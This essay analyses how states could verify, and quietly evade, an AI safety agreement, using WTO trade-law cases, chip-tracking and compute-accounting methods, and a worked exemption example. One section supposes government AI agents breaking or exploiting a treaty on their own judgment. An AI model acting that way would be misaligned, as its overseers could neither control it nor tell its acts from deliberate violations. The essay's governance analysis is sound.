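WTO members often "bind" a tariff, which means they promise not to raise it above a ceiling. In the mid-1990s Turkey raised the share of goods with a ceiling from 30 to about 47 percent and cut the average ceiling from about 41 to 30 percent. It also entered a customs union with the European Union, which required it to adopt the EU's lower tariffs on most goods. Meanwhile, the share of goods facing other barriers rose from about 2 percent in 1994 to 9 percent in 1997. Nearly all the barriers in 1997 were import authorisations,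 which can require a product to meet certain criteria before it enters the country. The average barrier restricted trade as much as a tariff of about 48 percent.

Limão and Tovar compared about 5,000 goods in 1997 and found that those with a tariff ceiling were more likely to have another barrier. A ceiling of zero raised the likelihood by about 13 percentage points. The effect shrank as the ceiling rose and disappeared at fairly high ceilings, as we would expect, since a high ceiling hardly restrains a government.

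Political sensitivity could explain this pattern if sensitive goods attract every kind of trade rule, including both ceilings and import authorisations, but two findings count against this. First, the effect was concentrated in goods whose ceilings had already begun to apply by 1997. Goods whose promised ceilings had not yet started showed no clear effect, although they should have been just as sensitive. Second, the results held when Limão and Tovar predicted Turkey's ceilings from those of five broadly similar countries that traded little with it, which rules out most explanations peculiar to Turkey.

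The new barriers replaced only part of the old protection. In industries with a trade association, which were therefore more likely to lobby, lowering a WTO ceiling by 20 percentage points made the other barriers more restrictive by the equivalent of a 4-point tariff, so Turkey took back about a fifth of what it had given up. The EU's tariffs had a stronger effect, but still not enough to cancel the cut. This is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement, because a commitment can be worth having even if governments undo part of it.

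Limão and Tovar also tested Turkey's explanation by comparing its barriers with those of other countries, a method from an earlier study by Lionel Fontagné and colleagues. If a product really endangers consumers, many governments should restrict it. Across 131 countries, governments had reported consumer or environmental barriers on about three quarters of nearly 5,000 goods, but only 185 goods faced them in at least 34 countries. Turkey restricted none of those 185. About half of the goods it did restrict were machinery and transport equipment, and it also restricted furniture and bedding.

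This makes Turkey's explanation doubtful, but less doubtful than it first appears. Machinery and transport equipment already made up about 40 percent of Turkey's imports, and machines can hurt people. The number 34 is also arbitrary.

### What the statistics cannot show

Even a perfect study of this kind provides little evidence about any single barrier. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 goods without a tariff ceiling have another barrier, and that 130 of 1,000 otherwise similar goods with a ceiling have one. About 80 of those 130 barriers would not exist without the ceilings, so the chance that a randomly chosen one replaced a tariff is 80/130, or about 62 percent. But the study does not identify which barriers are the 80, and the ministry defending its rule on bedding will always claim that the rule is one of the other 50.

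Results also differ between countries and periods. Limão and Tovar mention older work on the United States in 1970, where other trade barriers were more common in industries with higher tariffs. A government that wants to protect an industry may use every barrier available to it. Economists still disagree. Many studies find that governments replace tariffs with other barriers, though sometimes only weakly and mostly in developing countries, while a few find that the two rise and fall together.

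Some of this disagreement comes from the difficulty of measuring barriers. *Trade policy substitution* (Beverelli, Boffa and Keck, 2014), one of the studies in which the relationship varies by country or product, uses the specific trade concerns that members raise at the WTO. Concerns are a sensible measure because exporters complain about rules that hurt them, whereas a list of all regulations includes thousands that bother nobody. But a concern shows only that a government complained. A small country may lack the officials to pursue one, and a barrier that keeps a product out entirely may leave no exporter with enough at stake to ask for help.

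A verifier of an AI agreement would have far less data. Suppose that a country tests an average of twenty advanced models a year, and that the tests are independent events, so the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution. With no change in the law, a year with fourteen tests or fewer would then occur about once in ten years. A total of 28 or fewer over two years would have a chance of about 3 percent, and ten or fewer in a single year a chance of about 1 percent. Counting tests can therefore reveal within a year a measure that halves their number, but it takes longer to reveal one that cuts it by a third.

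Fontagné's comparison between countries may be more useful here because it works with small numbers. If nine parties to an agreement count supplying a model to a business as releasing it and the tenth does not, the tenth should explain why. An agreement between the United States and China would have only two parties, but the verifier could still compare a party's definition with those in other laws, such as SB 53.

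### Counting chips and checking what they do

AI researchers have concentrated on a different kind of evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how a verifier could oversee work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. The verifier would have to check that a state's declared work matches its description, and that the state has no large undeclared work. For both tasks they describe six "layers", or separate sources of assurance: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think any one of these could eventually verify compliance by itself, and that several together would make up for each other's weaknesses.

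A verifier would probably begin with AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that works on catastrophic risk from AI, recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. This is because only a few companies make the chips. Inspectors could visit known data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there. They could start immediately if the host government let them in.

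Future chips might also report their location remotely. A server sends the chip a signal and times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip with a round trip of four milliseconds can be at most 600 kilometres away. Several servers in different places would narrow down the location. The method needs chips that are better protected against tampering than current ones.

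The next step is to find out what the chips have been doing. In "compute accounting", a data centre keeps a register of its work and the verifier checks that the entries are true and leave too little time for anything forbidden. Take a data centre with 10,000 chips. In thirty days it has 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier confirms 6.9 million of them, 300,000 remain. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the unexplained hours could supply

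300,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 4.3 × 10^23 operations,

which is less than half a percent of a training run of 10^26.

To confirm an entry, the verifier could repeat part of the declared work and compare the results. That requires a small computing centre that both states trust not to leak the code or the model, and nobody has built one. Devices on the network cables and power meters could provide further evidence that the register is complete. Scher and Thiergart also like the simpler idea of limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions, which takes little data, but it could not work efficiently with other groups on a large training run. They believe this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

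Checking safety tests is a separate problem, because a state could be asked to trust results for a model it has never seen. Some chips can already run a program in a sealed area that keeps its contents secret even from the chip's owner. The two sides could approve a test in advance, run it there and confirm that the tested model is the one in use. But Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing AI models is still young, so even an authentic result may not show that a model is safe.

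The table summarises how far each method has come, based mainly on the judgements of Baker and colleagues and of Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | How many chips a site has, and that they stay there | Could start now, with the host's consent |
| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Need better-protected chips |
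| Security features in chips | What a chip has computed | Some are common, but serious security problems remain |
| Devices on network cables | Whether data traffic matches the declared work | Need design, manufacture and vetting by both sides |
| Power sensors and repeated work | Whether declared work accounts for a site's capacity | Unsolved technical problems, and no trusted computing centre yet |
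| Tests in sealed chip areas | That the right model took the agreed test | Simple versions are close, but may not be secure enough against a state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations of any kind | Ready, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Violations of any kind | In use for other treaties, but hard for third parties to check |

Researchers disagree about how soon verification could work. Harack and colleagues at Oxford concluded that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of their methods needed years of research first. The two views are closer than they sound, because Scher and Thiergart also think that inspectors with good access can often substitute for missing technology, though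 a government that refuses inspectors will have to wait for that technology.

Progress has been slow. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one type of add-on security processor for AI chips in less than two years. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed designing suitable network devices as an open problem. On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published the latest contribution, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by twelve Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity. It also helps that researchers from both countries agreed on a list of methods, because neither government is likely to accept devices that only the other side has examined.

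### What a technical check misses

Shih and colleagues also consider how to turn the goals of AI governance into claims that a verifier can check. A measure can defeat a commitment's purpose at this step. In the invented case, the goal is that nobody outside the laboratory should use an untested model, but the verifier checks the claim that every model on the register of releases has a test result, which is true because the register is empty.

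Baker and colleagues write that a verifier may be able to prove that a model used fewer than a certain number of operations. They add that somebody must still analyse separately whether such a rule achieves its purpose, and they leave that analysis to others.

Technical checks would still help the partner greatly. Suppose they confirmed that the country's laboratories had completed twenty large training runs and that its data centres were running the resulting models for a very large number of users. The partner could put these figures beside the government's empty report and ask for an explanation. Without the figures, it could not rule out that the laboratories had stopped making advanced models. But chips run a model the same way for a business customer as for a member of the public, so the measurements would not show whether the government had a good reason to distinguish between the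 two.

The next table applies the same reasoning to the six types of measure.

| Type of measure | Likely first sign | What technical checks add | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated threshold | Fewer leading models exceed the number each year | The size of each training run | Test results for models below the threshold |
| Narrow definition | A draft law defines a term in the agreement | Whether a model is serving many users | Customer numbers and incident records |
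| Exemption | More and more bodies claim it | The size of training runs at exempt bodies | A list of exempt bodies, with reasons |
| Secrecy law | Inspectors wait longer for records | Measurements that don't depend on company files | The date of each request and reply |
| Starved regulator | The budget stays flat while the work grows | Almost nothing | Staff numbers and time spent on each review |
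| Relocation | A tax law, or a rise in investment abroad | Where the chips are | Who owns and rents the foreign data centres |

Notification works well for a new definition or a tax credit, because each needs a legal text. It fails for an outdated threshold, because no government has to announce that it has left a law unchanged. Training records are the best source in that case, and they can give early warning. If twelve of a country's fifteen best models exceeded the threshold one year and only four did the next, the parties would know, well before all the tests stopped, that the threshold needed review.

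The technical checks would be unlikely to reveal that a regulator is understaffed. A sealed test can confirm that the right model produced a certain score, but not that an examiner read the report. The checks would be more useful for detecting the relocation of chips, because a chip's location is a physical fact, while the tax law that prompted the move may look like ordinary industrial policy.

Exemptions are the hardest to judge from measurements. The verifier may learn that a research institute carried out a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. That is far more than a university department could afford, but a government could have good scientific reasons to pay for it. To judge whether the run was really for research, the verifier would have to know who chose the project, who paid, and whether a company was selling the model a few months later.

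### Papers and people

Most of the missing information is ordinary government paperwork. The partner needs to see draft laws early enough to object before laboratories adapt to them. Reading all this paperwork once took a large staff, but current AI models could search every bill, decree and budget in both countries for terms relevant to the agreement. The chair of the WTO's subsidies committee has announced a webinar for early 2027 on using AI to prepare notifications. Software that helps a government find the measures it should report could also help its partner find those it left out. A human lawyer would still have to decide which results matter.

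A budget is easy to obtain but hard to interpret, because one line may pay for several jobs. Under the agreement, each regulator could file a short yearly return listing the number of examiners, the number of models received, the hours spent on each model, and the number of models approved by law because the review deadline passed. Within months, the last figure would have exposed the understaffed agency described earlier.

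Exemption lists need names, dates and reasons. Dates matter because a sudden rush of applications after an agreement takes effect is more suspicious than a steady trickle before it. Some names will be secret, but a government could still give the number of secret exemptions and roughly how much computing they cover, so that its partner could at least see whether use of the exemption was growing.

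Some facts never appear in documents that outsiders can request, but the people who know them may be willing to talk. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists whistleblower protection as a verification method. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and close to ready, though they can't say how well the programmes would work against a determined state. Their proposals concern people who know about hidden data centres or false declarations. For a neutral law, the best witnesses would more often be a regulator's examiners, or company lawyers who heard why a definition had changed.

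These witnesses may lack legal protection, because many laws protect employees who report a crime or a breach of the rules, and a facially neutral measure is neither. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers this gap unusually well. It defines breaches to include acts that "defeat the object or the purpose of the rules" as well as unlawful ones, and the EU AI Act extends the directive's protection to people who report infringements of the act. An international agreement could borrow the definition almost word for word.

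However, the directive does not override national rules on classified information, so an official who learned of an exemption through secret work would still take a serious risk by revealing it. That official might be the only person who could tell the partner why the exemption exists.

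## What makes AI safety agreements harder to police than trade rules?

Even if the official speaks up and the partner learns that the exemption has no good reason behind it, the partner still has to bring a case. This is easier in trade disputes, because a panel can usually compare two groups of products and some exporter has usually lost money. A dispute over an AI agreement might involve neither a clear comparison nor a financial loss, and the technology could change drastically before a ruling.

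### What to compare

In the Chilean case, the judges could compare how Chile treated imported whisky and Chilean pisco. A promise to test advanced models offers no similar comparison, because a weak rule can be equally lenient to every laboratory in the country.

Panels can apply some trade rules without comparing how a state treats foreign and domestic producers. Article XI of the GATT, for example, bans most quotas and prohibitions on imports and exports, so a panel checks the measure against the ban itself. A verifier can check a commitment to test every model above a certain size in the same way. The verifier needs a comparator mainly when the agreement leaves something open, such as the meaning of "release", and then has to estimate what would have happened without the measure.

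A country's test count can be compared with the year before the measure, but a fall from 20 tests to 12 could mean that two laboratories merged, or that developers now train fewer and larger models. Comparison with other parties to the agreement can help to separate these explanations. If tests in four other countries fell from 80 to 72 over the same period, or by 10 percent, the same rate of decline would have left the first country with 18 tests, so six of the eight missing tests still need explaining. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that all the countries would have changed at the same rate without the measure, and it fails if they have all adopted the same loophole. In an agreement between only the United States and China, each country could be compared only with the other, and either could plausibly say that its industry is different.

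A verifier can also compare favoured and unfavoured developers within one country. If a licensing act exempts research institutes, the verifier can check whether those institutes train much the same models as the licensed companies. This comparison is the closest to what trade panels do. It works well for exemptions, but not for a measure like the consumer protection act, which loosens the rules for everyone.

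### Who would complain

Only governments can bring a WTO case, but companies often find the barrier, collect the evidence and press their government to act, as Kodak did in 1995 before the United States brought the film case. A weakened AI safety rule is less likely to draw complaints, because the laboratories it spares won't object and the people it endangers live in many countries and mostly don't know about it. If an untested model happens to be safe, there is no injured party to complain.

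Countries with little money or power rarely bring trade disputes. Reich (2017), in *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system*, found that the least developed countries made up about 22 percent of the WTO's members but had requested consultations only once in two decades, when Bangladesh complained about Indian duties on its batteries. India dropped the duties. Reich suggests that poor countries may be unable to afford the lawyers, fear reprisals from powerful states, or lack officials who would recognise a violation. A country that relies on American or Chinese AI models would face the same obstacles, and it might not be a party to the agreement.

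Laboratories in the stricter country are the nearest equivalent to exporters. They pay for tests and delay their products while foreign competitors do neither. But they would be just as happy if their own government dropped its tests, and that is probably easier to lobby for. Independent evaluators know more than anyone else outside the laboratories, but they need the laboratories' permission to work. They may also be unsure how to interpret what they find. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its assessment had several plausible interpretations.

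That leaves the partner government, which has the strongest interest in complaining but may keep quiet because it wants to protect a trade deal or use the same loophole. Environmental treaties have addressed this by letting others start a case. The Aarhus Convention of 1998, which gives the public rights to environmental information, has a compliance committee that hears complaints from any member of the public, and most of its cases have begun that way. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the treaty's secretariat can raise a state's failure to comply. The United States and China are unlikely to let each other's citizens file complaints, but a small secretariat with the right to ask questions seems more achievable.

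### Eighteen months and five doublings

WTO rules generally give a panel six months, or three in urgent cases (quoted in *The Timing of Panel Reports*, 2018). Even with an extension, it should finish within nine months. *Informing WTO Reform* (Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste, 2020) compares these deadlines with practice between 1995 and mid-2020. The last column of the table adds a calculation about AI, explained below.

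| Stage | Deadline or guideline | Average length | Total so far | Doublings of AI time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 2 months | 5.4 months | 5.4 months | 1.5 |
| Panel | 9 months | 17.1 months | 22.5 months | 6.3 |
| Appeal | 2 to 3 months | 4.3 months | 26.8 months | 7.4 |
| Time to comply, if the parties agree on it | 15 months | 9.7 months | 36.5 months | 10.1 |
| Panel on whether the loser has complied | 3 months | 13.2 months | 49.7 months | 13.8 |

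The totals are rough, since many disputes skip a stage and some take longer. The Cato Institute's *Trade Justice Delayed Trade Justice Denied* describes a Korean complaint about American duties on washing machines that lasted more than four years from the first request to the end of the compliance period, including 779 days at the panel stage. *Busier than ever* (2018), a working paper from a Geneva institute, attributes such delays to more complex cases and a staff shortage.

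METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double five times, a 32-fold increase, during an 18-month case, which is slightly longer than the average panel stage. A state could complain about models that manage one-hour tasks and get its ruling when the newest models manage 32-hour tasks. The longest horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours by November 2026, and an average WTO case that began with consultations in March 2025 would still be waiting for its panel report.

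The figure of 32 is approximate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every alternative assumption tested. A 10 percent change in either direction would put the factor between about 23 and 47. The technology writer Ramez Naam raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), citing internal data from OpenAI and Google on the work their models actually do. At a success rate of 80 percent, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure, which had also grown much more slowly since June. If useful ability doubled only every nine months, it would grow fourfold during an 18-month case.

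Delay would be a problem however fast models were improving. A country that releases twenty advanced models a year would release thirty untested ones during an 18-month delay.

Interim measures, which protect a complainant until the tribunal has ruled, could help. WTO panels cannot order them, but the International Court of Justice can, and it can act quickly. Ukraine asked it for an order two days after Russia's invasion in February 2022, and less than three weeks later the court told Russia to suspend its military operations. Russia ignored the order. A tribunal for AI could ask laboratories to keep testing their models until it has ruled on the new definition, which would be much easier to accept than suspending a military operation.

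Whether such an order is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let p be the chance that the measure defeats the agreement, H the expected harm if untested models are released during the case, and D the loss from testing them unnecessarily. The order makes sense if pH is greater than (1 - p)D. If p is 30 percent, the figure for one warning sign in the earlier invented example, H has to be more than 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, times D. A few weeks of unnecessary testing does little harm compared with a serious accident, so a tribunal could often justify the order on weak evidence. An order to stop releasing models altogether would be far more burdensome and need a much stronger case.

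The parties could also agree on the trigger beforehand. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two countries to trust each other. The parties would not have to wait for a tribunal, but somebody would still have to define the warning signs. If each government defined them in its own law, it could choose definitions that never triggered the brakes.

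### When a state pleads national security

Article XXI of the GATT lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms or supplies for a military establishment, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". For decades, some governments argued that the words "it considers" left the whole matter to the state invoking the exception, and no panel ruled on the question.

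A WTO panel first ruled on the national security exception in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It invoked national security and argued that the panel had no power to review that claim. The United States, a third party in the case, agreed that the panel lacked this power.

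The panel decided it could review part of the plea. It treated the existence of an emergency as a question of fact and found that one had existed between Russia and Ukraine since 2014. A state may largely decide for itself what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith and describe them well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more the state has to explain. Its measures must also be a plausible way to protect those interests. Russia met this undemanding standard and won.

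Saudi Arabia lost part of a case under a similar clause in 2020. It had cut relations with Qatar and made it hard for a Qatari broadcaster to hire Saudi lawyers, and the panel accepted this as a security measure. But Saudi Arabia had also declined to prosecute a pirate service that copied the broadcaster's channels, and the panel saw no connection between that and its security.

In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, saying that imports threatened industries its defence depended on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained to the WTO. In December 2022 WTO panels ruled that worldwide overcapacity in steel and aluminium was not an emergency in international relations, which they took to mean critical or serious tensions. The United States rejected the rulings and said the WTO had no right to review its security decisions. The WTO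 has since named growing use of the security exceptions as a problem, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

Trade law can treat security as an exception because most traded goods have little to do with it. Advanced AI is closely tied to security, so an AI agreement that copied Article XXI might exempt nearly everything it was meant to cover. The plausibility test would still catch some abuses. For example, a government would struggle to explain how its security required selling an untested chatbot to forty thousand businesses. It would have less trouble justifying the sale of a model that its intelligence services also used.

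Arms control treaties offer a better solution. Because they deal with little except security, they generally have no broad security exception and instead let a state withdraw. A party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice and say what the events are. Withdrawal is public and far harder for a government than quietly declaring a laboratory exempt. However, a government with a real but narrow secret to protect would have to reveal it or leave the agreement, so the drafters would probably also need a limited rule for military sites.

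### Appeals to an empty court

The United States never had to comply with the steel rulings, because it appealed to the Appellate Body in January 2023. WTO members can't adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and this appeal will stay pending as long as the Appellate Body has no judges. This tactic, which lawyers call "appealing into the void", gives every losing state a veto over the ruling against it, which the founders of the WTO had tried to abolish.

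The position in 2026 is much the same. On 24 February, 130 countries proposed to start filling the seven vacancies, and the United States blocked the proposal for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). The United States had also just appealed to the same empty body after losing a case that China had brought about tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, an American climate law. The European Union, which wants the Appellate Body restored, also appealed to it in November 2025, over a ruling on subsidies. In its *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), it promises more detail "when an appeal instance becomes available".

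Members still use the system, but less often. They requested an average of 19 consultations a year in the 2010s and 8.5 a year from 2020 to 2025, according to UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body. MLex reports a slight recovery, from ten new disputes in 2024 to thirteen in 2025.

In 2020 the European Union, China and twenty other members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), in which arbitrators hear appeals between the members that have joined. *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026) again urged others to join. The MPIA works at least sometimes. In July 2025 its arbitrators ruled for the European Union in a dispute about Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing in other countries. The United States has not joined, so the MPIA can't hear disputes between the United States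 and China.

The main lesson for an AI agreement is about appointments. A WTO member can block the choice of appeal judges but not of panellists. If the parties to a dispute can't agree on a panel within twenty days, either may ask the WTO's director-general to complete it, and Hoekman and colleagues found that the director-general had done so in about 70 percent of cases. An AI agreement could name an outsider to appoint the tribunal if the parties fail to, and could let a ruling take effect while an appeal is pending. Neither provision would force a great power to obey, but a government would have to defy a ruling openly instead of stalling it on appeal.

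### Harm that a ruling cannot undo

A state that loses a WTO case normally has to change its law but does not have to compensate for past losses. The European Union kept unlawful banana import rules for about twenty years. Ecuador won its case and received permission to retaliate, but as Hoekman and colleagues point out, it never got compensation for the trade it had lost, and retaliation by so small an economy was unlikely to hurt Europe. In practice, a rich state can accept retaliation and keep its measure.

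A late ruling may be tolerable when the damage is lost banana sales. It is harder to accept when an untested model helps someone build a weapon, or when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can copy published weights. If a ruling came a year later, the government could comply fully by amending its definition of "release" the next day, but the copies would remain.

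Drafters of AI agreements don't have to copy this feature of trade law. Under general international law, a state that breaks an obligation owes full reparation for the damage, and states have sometimes agreed to pay even without a breach. A 1972 convention makes a country liable for any damage its space objects cause on the ground. When the nuclear-powered Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. A similar rule for AI would be particularly attractive for neutral measures, because the injured state would not have to show that the measure broke the agreement or that anyone meant harm. It would still have to prove which model caused the damage, which is likely to be harder than identifying pieces of a satellite.

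Some harm is also reversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. An agreement could therefore set looser rules for models that stay on a company's servers and require tests before anyone publishes weights.

### Fewer companies and fewer chips

AI is in some ways easier to verify than trade. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, counts perhaps two dozen organisations at the frontier of AI in the United States and China, compared with 50,000 exporters affected by earlier trade controls. A verifier could get to know each organisation, including its lawyers, data centres and usual release schedule, and would notice if all of them changed their contracts in the same month.

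The supply of chips is concentrated. The Dutch company ASML has been the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. This bottleneck, which has no equivalent for whisky or cigarettes, makes it practical to track chips from the factory.

Neither advantage is certain to last. According to the essay itself, open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are spreading a capability that a few laboratories used to control. American export controls have given China a strong reason to make its own chips. Washington may also bargain with the controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and considers a middle path more likely. If chip controls can be traded for tariff cuts, a verifier can't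 rely on them to track chips.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building treaty compliance into the AI agents that states increasingly use. These agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A treaty-following agent would obey its government but refuse any instruction that would violate a designated treaty. The idea extends an earlier proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others for agents that follow domestic law.

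The article makes a good case that ordinary AI agents would make treaties harder to trust. An agent that is loyal to its government and indifferent to law would be less likely than an official to resist an improper order or leak it to the press, and it has no career or foreign bank account to lose. It might also break or exploit a treaty without orders because it judged that this would help its government. Other states could not distinguish this from a deliberate violation and might assume it was one. Fewer leaks would matter a great deal for detecting neutral measures, because a government that replaced its regulator's examiners with such agents would remove some of the most likely witnesses.

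The proposal would do less about the measures themselves. A treaty-following agent refuses to violate the treaty's terms, but a facially neutral measure doesn't violate them. If a ministry asked the agent to draft the consumer protection act, the agent could check the agreement, find that it leaves the definition of "release" to national law, and write the act. The article presents such agents as a possible way for states to show that they mean to respect "the intent of the treaty, not just its letter". It also discusses agents that interpret treaties under the Vienna Convention, which requires interpreters to consider a treaty's object and purpose. Such an agent might at least warn the ministry. But experienced lawyers read the ABM Treaty in opposite ways, and a government that trains its own agent can teach it the more convenient reading.

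The article also leaves private developers aside for now and focuses on AI agents that states deploy. In the invented case, the laboratories are private companies acting lawfully, so a government's AI agent would have nothing to refuse. The partner would also need to confirm that the agents in use were the treaty-following ones. The article expects less intrusive inspections, which may be right for military operations, but somebody would still have to inspect the agents. The proposal seems most useful against flagrant violations by a state's own software. For neutral laws, it might be better for both governments to approve one such agent and have it comment on each other's drafts, with people deciding how to respond to its objections.

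### Trade pressure behind a pacing deal

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes a pacing deal, in which the United States and China both slow the development of more powerful AI. It argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one.

A country that responds to a violation by abandoning its own safety tests can make its models less safe. Cutting trade would give it a way to retaliate that hurts the other side without making any model less safe.

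In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) argues for keeping safety talks separate from economic competition with China. She notes that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has already warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain the country. A threat to restrict trade would confirm that suspicion.

Recent trade pressure on China has also worked poorly. China Focus borrows three conditions for success from the political scientist William Norris: the threatening state must depend less on the trade than its target does, the target must have no other trading partners to turn to, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. Tariffs met none of them. China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but much of the trade moved to countries such as Vietnam and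 Mexico. China also controls about 70 percent of the world's rare earth supply. After it restricted rare earth exports in 2025, the United States shelved a rule that would have extended American export controls to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. A pacing deal would most clearly fail the third condition, unless China came to see a slower pace as in its own interest.

Using trade pressure to secure an agreement would make neutral measures a harder problem. This is an inference from trade law cases, and neither Salib nor his critics discuss it. A government that signs to escape tariffs has a strong incentive to follow the exact wording and concede nothing more, much as Turkey cut its tariffs and put up other barriers. If pressure did produce a pacing deal, the United States should expect the same and would have to be willing to renew the threat over something as small as a definition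 in a consumer law. It may have little leverage left if the two countries' trade truce lapses in January 2027 and tariffs rise anyway.

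## How would a verifier test a suspect measure, step by step?

A government should be fairly sure that a definition in another country's consumer law does harm before threatening a trade war over it. A verifier could check by working through the eight steps in the table. No verifier has tried them, and no tribunal or researcher is known to have proposed the procedure as a whole. Most of the steps come from trade cases, where panels were protecting competition, so using them to protect AI safety is an inference.

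| Step | What the verifier does | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Writes down in one sentence what the commitment should achieve | The Vienna Convention's rule on interpreting treaties |
| 2. Measure | Records what the law says, who qualifies and when it took effect | WTO complaints, which must identify the measure |
| 3. Comparator | Chooses a year, country or group to compare with | Chile's tax on spirits |
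| 4. Loss of effect | Estimates how much less the commitment now achieves | The oilseeds case |
| 5. Design | Checks who falls on each side of the law's dividing lines | The Japanese and Chilean spirits cases |
| 6. Justification | Asks for the government's reasons and compares them with its records | The clove cigarettes case |
| 7. Alternative | Looks for a law that serves the same aim and harms the commitment less | The 1994 car panel |
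| 8. Response | Chooses a response that fits the strength of the evidence | None in trade law |

A verifier who finds no loss of effect at step 4 can stop there, so few governments would have to explain themselves.

### The accredited facilities

Suppose a treaty requires safety tests for all large training runs but lets each party exempt runs at "accredited public facilities". The drafters were thinking of weather services and university computing centres, none of which trained large AI models at the time. One party then passes a research infrastructure act that defines a public facility as any data centre in which the state owns at least 10 percent. The act doesn't name any laboratory, and it lets the industry ministry decide which of these facilities to accredit.

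The country's laboratories carry out 20 large runs a year. Three laboratories close to the government carry out 12 of these, and four others carry out the remaining eight. Before the act, the national testing agency tested all 20. A year after the act, the ministry has accredited the data centres of the three laboratories close to the government and of one other, which carries out two runs a year. Their 14 runs are exempt, so the agency now tests only six.

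The verifier starts by writing down the treaty's purpose, which is that every large training run should undergo a safety test to the agreed standard. The simplest comparison is with the year before the act. Because the laboratories still carry out 20 runs, a merger or a slow year can't explain the fall in tests. The verifier can check the government's total number of runs because large runs need large data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, according to the United Nations brief.

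The treaty has lost 14 of its 20 tests, or 70 percent. The loss in coverage could be greater if the exempt runs are the largest. If each exempt run used 10^27 operations and each tested run 2 × 10^26, the tests would cover 30 percent of the runs but only about 8 percent of the computing.

A trade lawyer would probably notice first that all 12 of the favourites' runs are exempt, but only two of the other eight are. This favouritism suggests why the government passed the act, but it is not the harm the treaty was meant to prevent. We can separate the favouritism from that harm by changing who gets the exemption.

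| Version of the act | Favourites' runs exempt | Other runs exempt | Runs still tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| As passed | 12 of 12 | 2 of 8 | 6 |
| Even-handed | 9 of 12 | 6 of 8 | 5 |
| Everyone exempt | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| A small favour | 3 of 12 | 0 of 8 | 17 |

The even-handed version exempts 75 percent of each group, yet it leaves fewer tests than the act as passed. The small favour is plain favouritism, but it removes only three of the treaty's tests.

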